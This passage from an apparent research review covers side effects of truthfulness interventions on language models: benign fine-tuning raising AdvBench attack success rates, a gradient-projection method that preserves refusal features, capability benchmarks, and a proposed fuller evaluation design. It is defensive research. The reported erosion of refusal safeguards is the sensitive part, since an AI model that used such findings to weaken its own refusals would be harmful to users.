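Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even without an intervention to improve truthfulness. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless commonsense questions, and the attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 9.2% with standard fine-tuning and to 2.9% with LoRA.

Fine-tuning can also make hallucination worse. After LoRA training on the commonsense questions, MC1 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 47.3% to 43.8%, and MC2 from 63.0% to 58.7%. Llama's scores fell less. Yang and colleagues suggest one general reason is that training and evaluation after pretraining reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The commonsense questions fit that description because they have no option to abstain, although Mahmoud and colleagues instead emphasise the shared heads.

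Their remedy works during fine-tuning. They first apply a sparse autoencoder to the overlapping heads and keep the features linked to refusals but not to false answers. At each training step, they then remove from the gradient $g$ the part that lies in the space spanned by these refusal features:

$$g^\perp = g - \Pi g$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection onto that space. This is the same kind of subtraction that StyliTruth uses, applied to the training update instead of a steering vector.

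With this protection, the attack success rate for Llama was 0.6% on AdvBench and zero on StrongReject. Average accuracy on the commonsense tests was 75.1%, close to LoRA's 76.4%, and MC1 was 36.5%, slightly above the untrained model's 34.8%. The method also used 200 harmful prompts that the LoRA baseline didn't have, but those prompts probably don't explain the result, because protecting 100 random features per layer in the same way left the AdvBench rate at 3.1%. When 10% of the training data consisted of harmful instructions and answers, the rate was 40.0% with random features and 4.0% with the chosen ones.

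Mahmoud and colleagues didn't apply the remedy to ITI or TruthX, the methods where the problem arose. In principle, one could subtract the refusal directions from a truthfulness vector before adding it, but if refusal and truthfulness share features, this would also remove some of the truthfulness.

Training that targets activations doesn't have to damage general capability much. Yang and colleagues report these results for CASAL on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), GPQA (difficult science questions) and MT-Bench (conversations that another model scores out of 10).

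| Training | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | GPQA (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.01 | 77.48 | 33.31 | 7.38 |
| SFT | 67.90 | 75.66 | 32.82 | 7.44 |
| DPO | 68.03 | 78.16 | 31.43 | 7.39 |
| GRPO | 67.73 | 76.66 | 31.92 | 7.44 |
| CASAL | 68.04 | 77.02 | 33.18 | 7.57 |

None of CASAL's differences is large enough to suggest harm. Yang and colleagues also compared CASAL with contrastive activation addition. Both methods left the model attempting about equally few questions whose answers it didn't know, but activation addition made it worse at questions it had been answering correctly, as one would expect from a fixed vector. Wu and colleagues report no significant loss for Iter-AHMCL on MMLU or on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark.

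These results rule out a collapse like Lin-AcT's. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so CASAL's true loss there is unlikely to exceed about 1 point. A loss of 2 points could go undetected on GSM8K, which has about 1,300 questions, or on GPQA, which has only a few hundred.

### What the usual tests miss

The most likely side effect of training a model to abstain is that it also abstains on questions it could answer, and MMLU can fail to detect this. Evaluators usually compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, so a model that would have written "I don't know" still gets credit if the correct letter has the highest probability. This may be why CASAL's MMLU score didn't change even though its accuracy on known PopQA questions fell by about 6 points.

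A test scored on a single letter, such as MMLU, is also a poor measure of long answers. Suppose an edit adds a 0.1% chance at each token that the text goes wrong beyond recovery. MMLU wouldn't detect this, but 63% of 1,000-token answers would fail. Errors also compound in multi-step reasoning. If accuracy per step falls from 99% to 98%, the chance of getting 20 steps right falls from 82% to 67%. GSM8K's problems are too short to show much of this, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't systematically tested CASAL on reasoning models or long answers.

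An edit can harm a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right, without changing its accuracy. On a two-option test, for example, doubling the log-odds of every answer leaves the ranking and therefore the accuracy unchanged, but an answer's probability can rise from 80% to 94%. This would mislead users and hallucination detectors that rely on the model's confidence. TruthX's stronger setting for multiple choice is an obvious case to check.

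Evaluations may also miss damage to creative writing. Reversing TruthX's edit produced text about unicorns and time-travelling dragons, which suggests that the normal edit moves a model away from fantasy. That helps with questions about fortune cookies but might make the model worse at writing children's stories. MT-Bench includes some writing tasks, but an average over all its conversations could easily hide such a loss.

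### An adequate test

A fair test would measure truthfulness and general capability on the same edited model, at the same intervention strength. Researchers would repeat it at several strengths and plot capability loss against truthfulness gain, so that they could compare methods at the same gain. With only one result per method, they can't tell whether A-LQR damages capability more than ODESteer or was just applied more strongly.

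The benchmarks should include at least one task on which each plausible kind of damage would show:

- Open questions that the unedited model answers correctly, with refusals and empty replies counted as losses.
- Long factual answers, checked claim by claim.
- Problems that need dozens of steps.
- Confidence compared with accuracy.
- Harmful requests, along with harmless ones that sound similar.
- Stories and other requests for invention, judged without showing the judge which model wrote them.

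Researchers should also count how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, because an unchanged average can hide many changes in both directions. Counting these changes also makes the comparison more precise. If an edit changes whether the answer is right on 6% of questions, the standard error of the net change is about $\sqrt{0.06/n}$, which is 0.9 points for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and 0.2 points for MMLU. A claim that an edit does no harm would then mean that the data exclude any loss larger than a limit set in advance, such as 1 point.

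Finally, each test needs two controls. Adding a random vector would show how much of the damage and the gain comes simply from disturbing the model. Instructing the model to be accurate and admit ignorance would show whether the edit is worth its side effects, since an instruction doesn't directly edit the weights or activations, and users can remove it when they want fiction.
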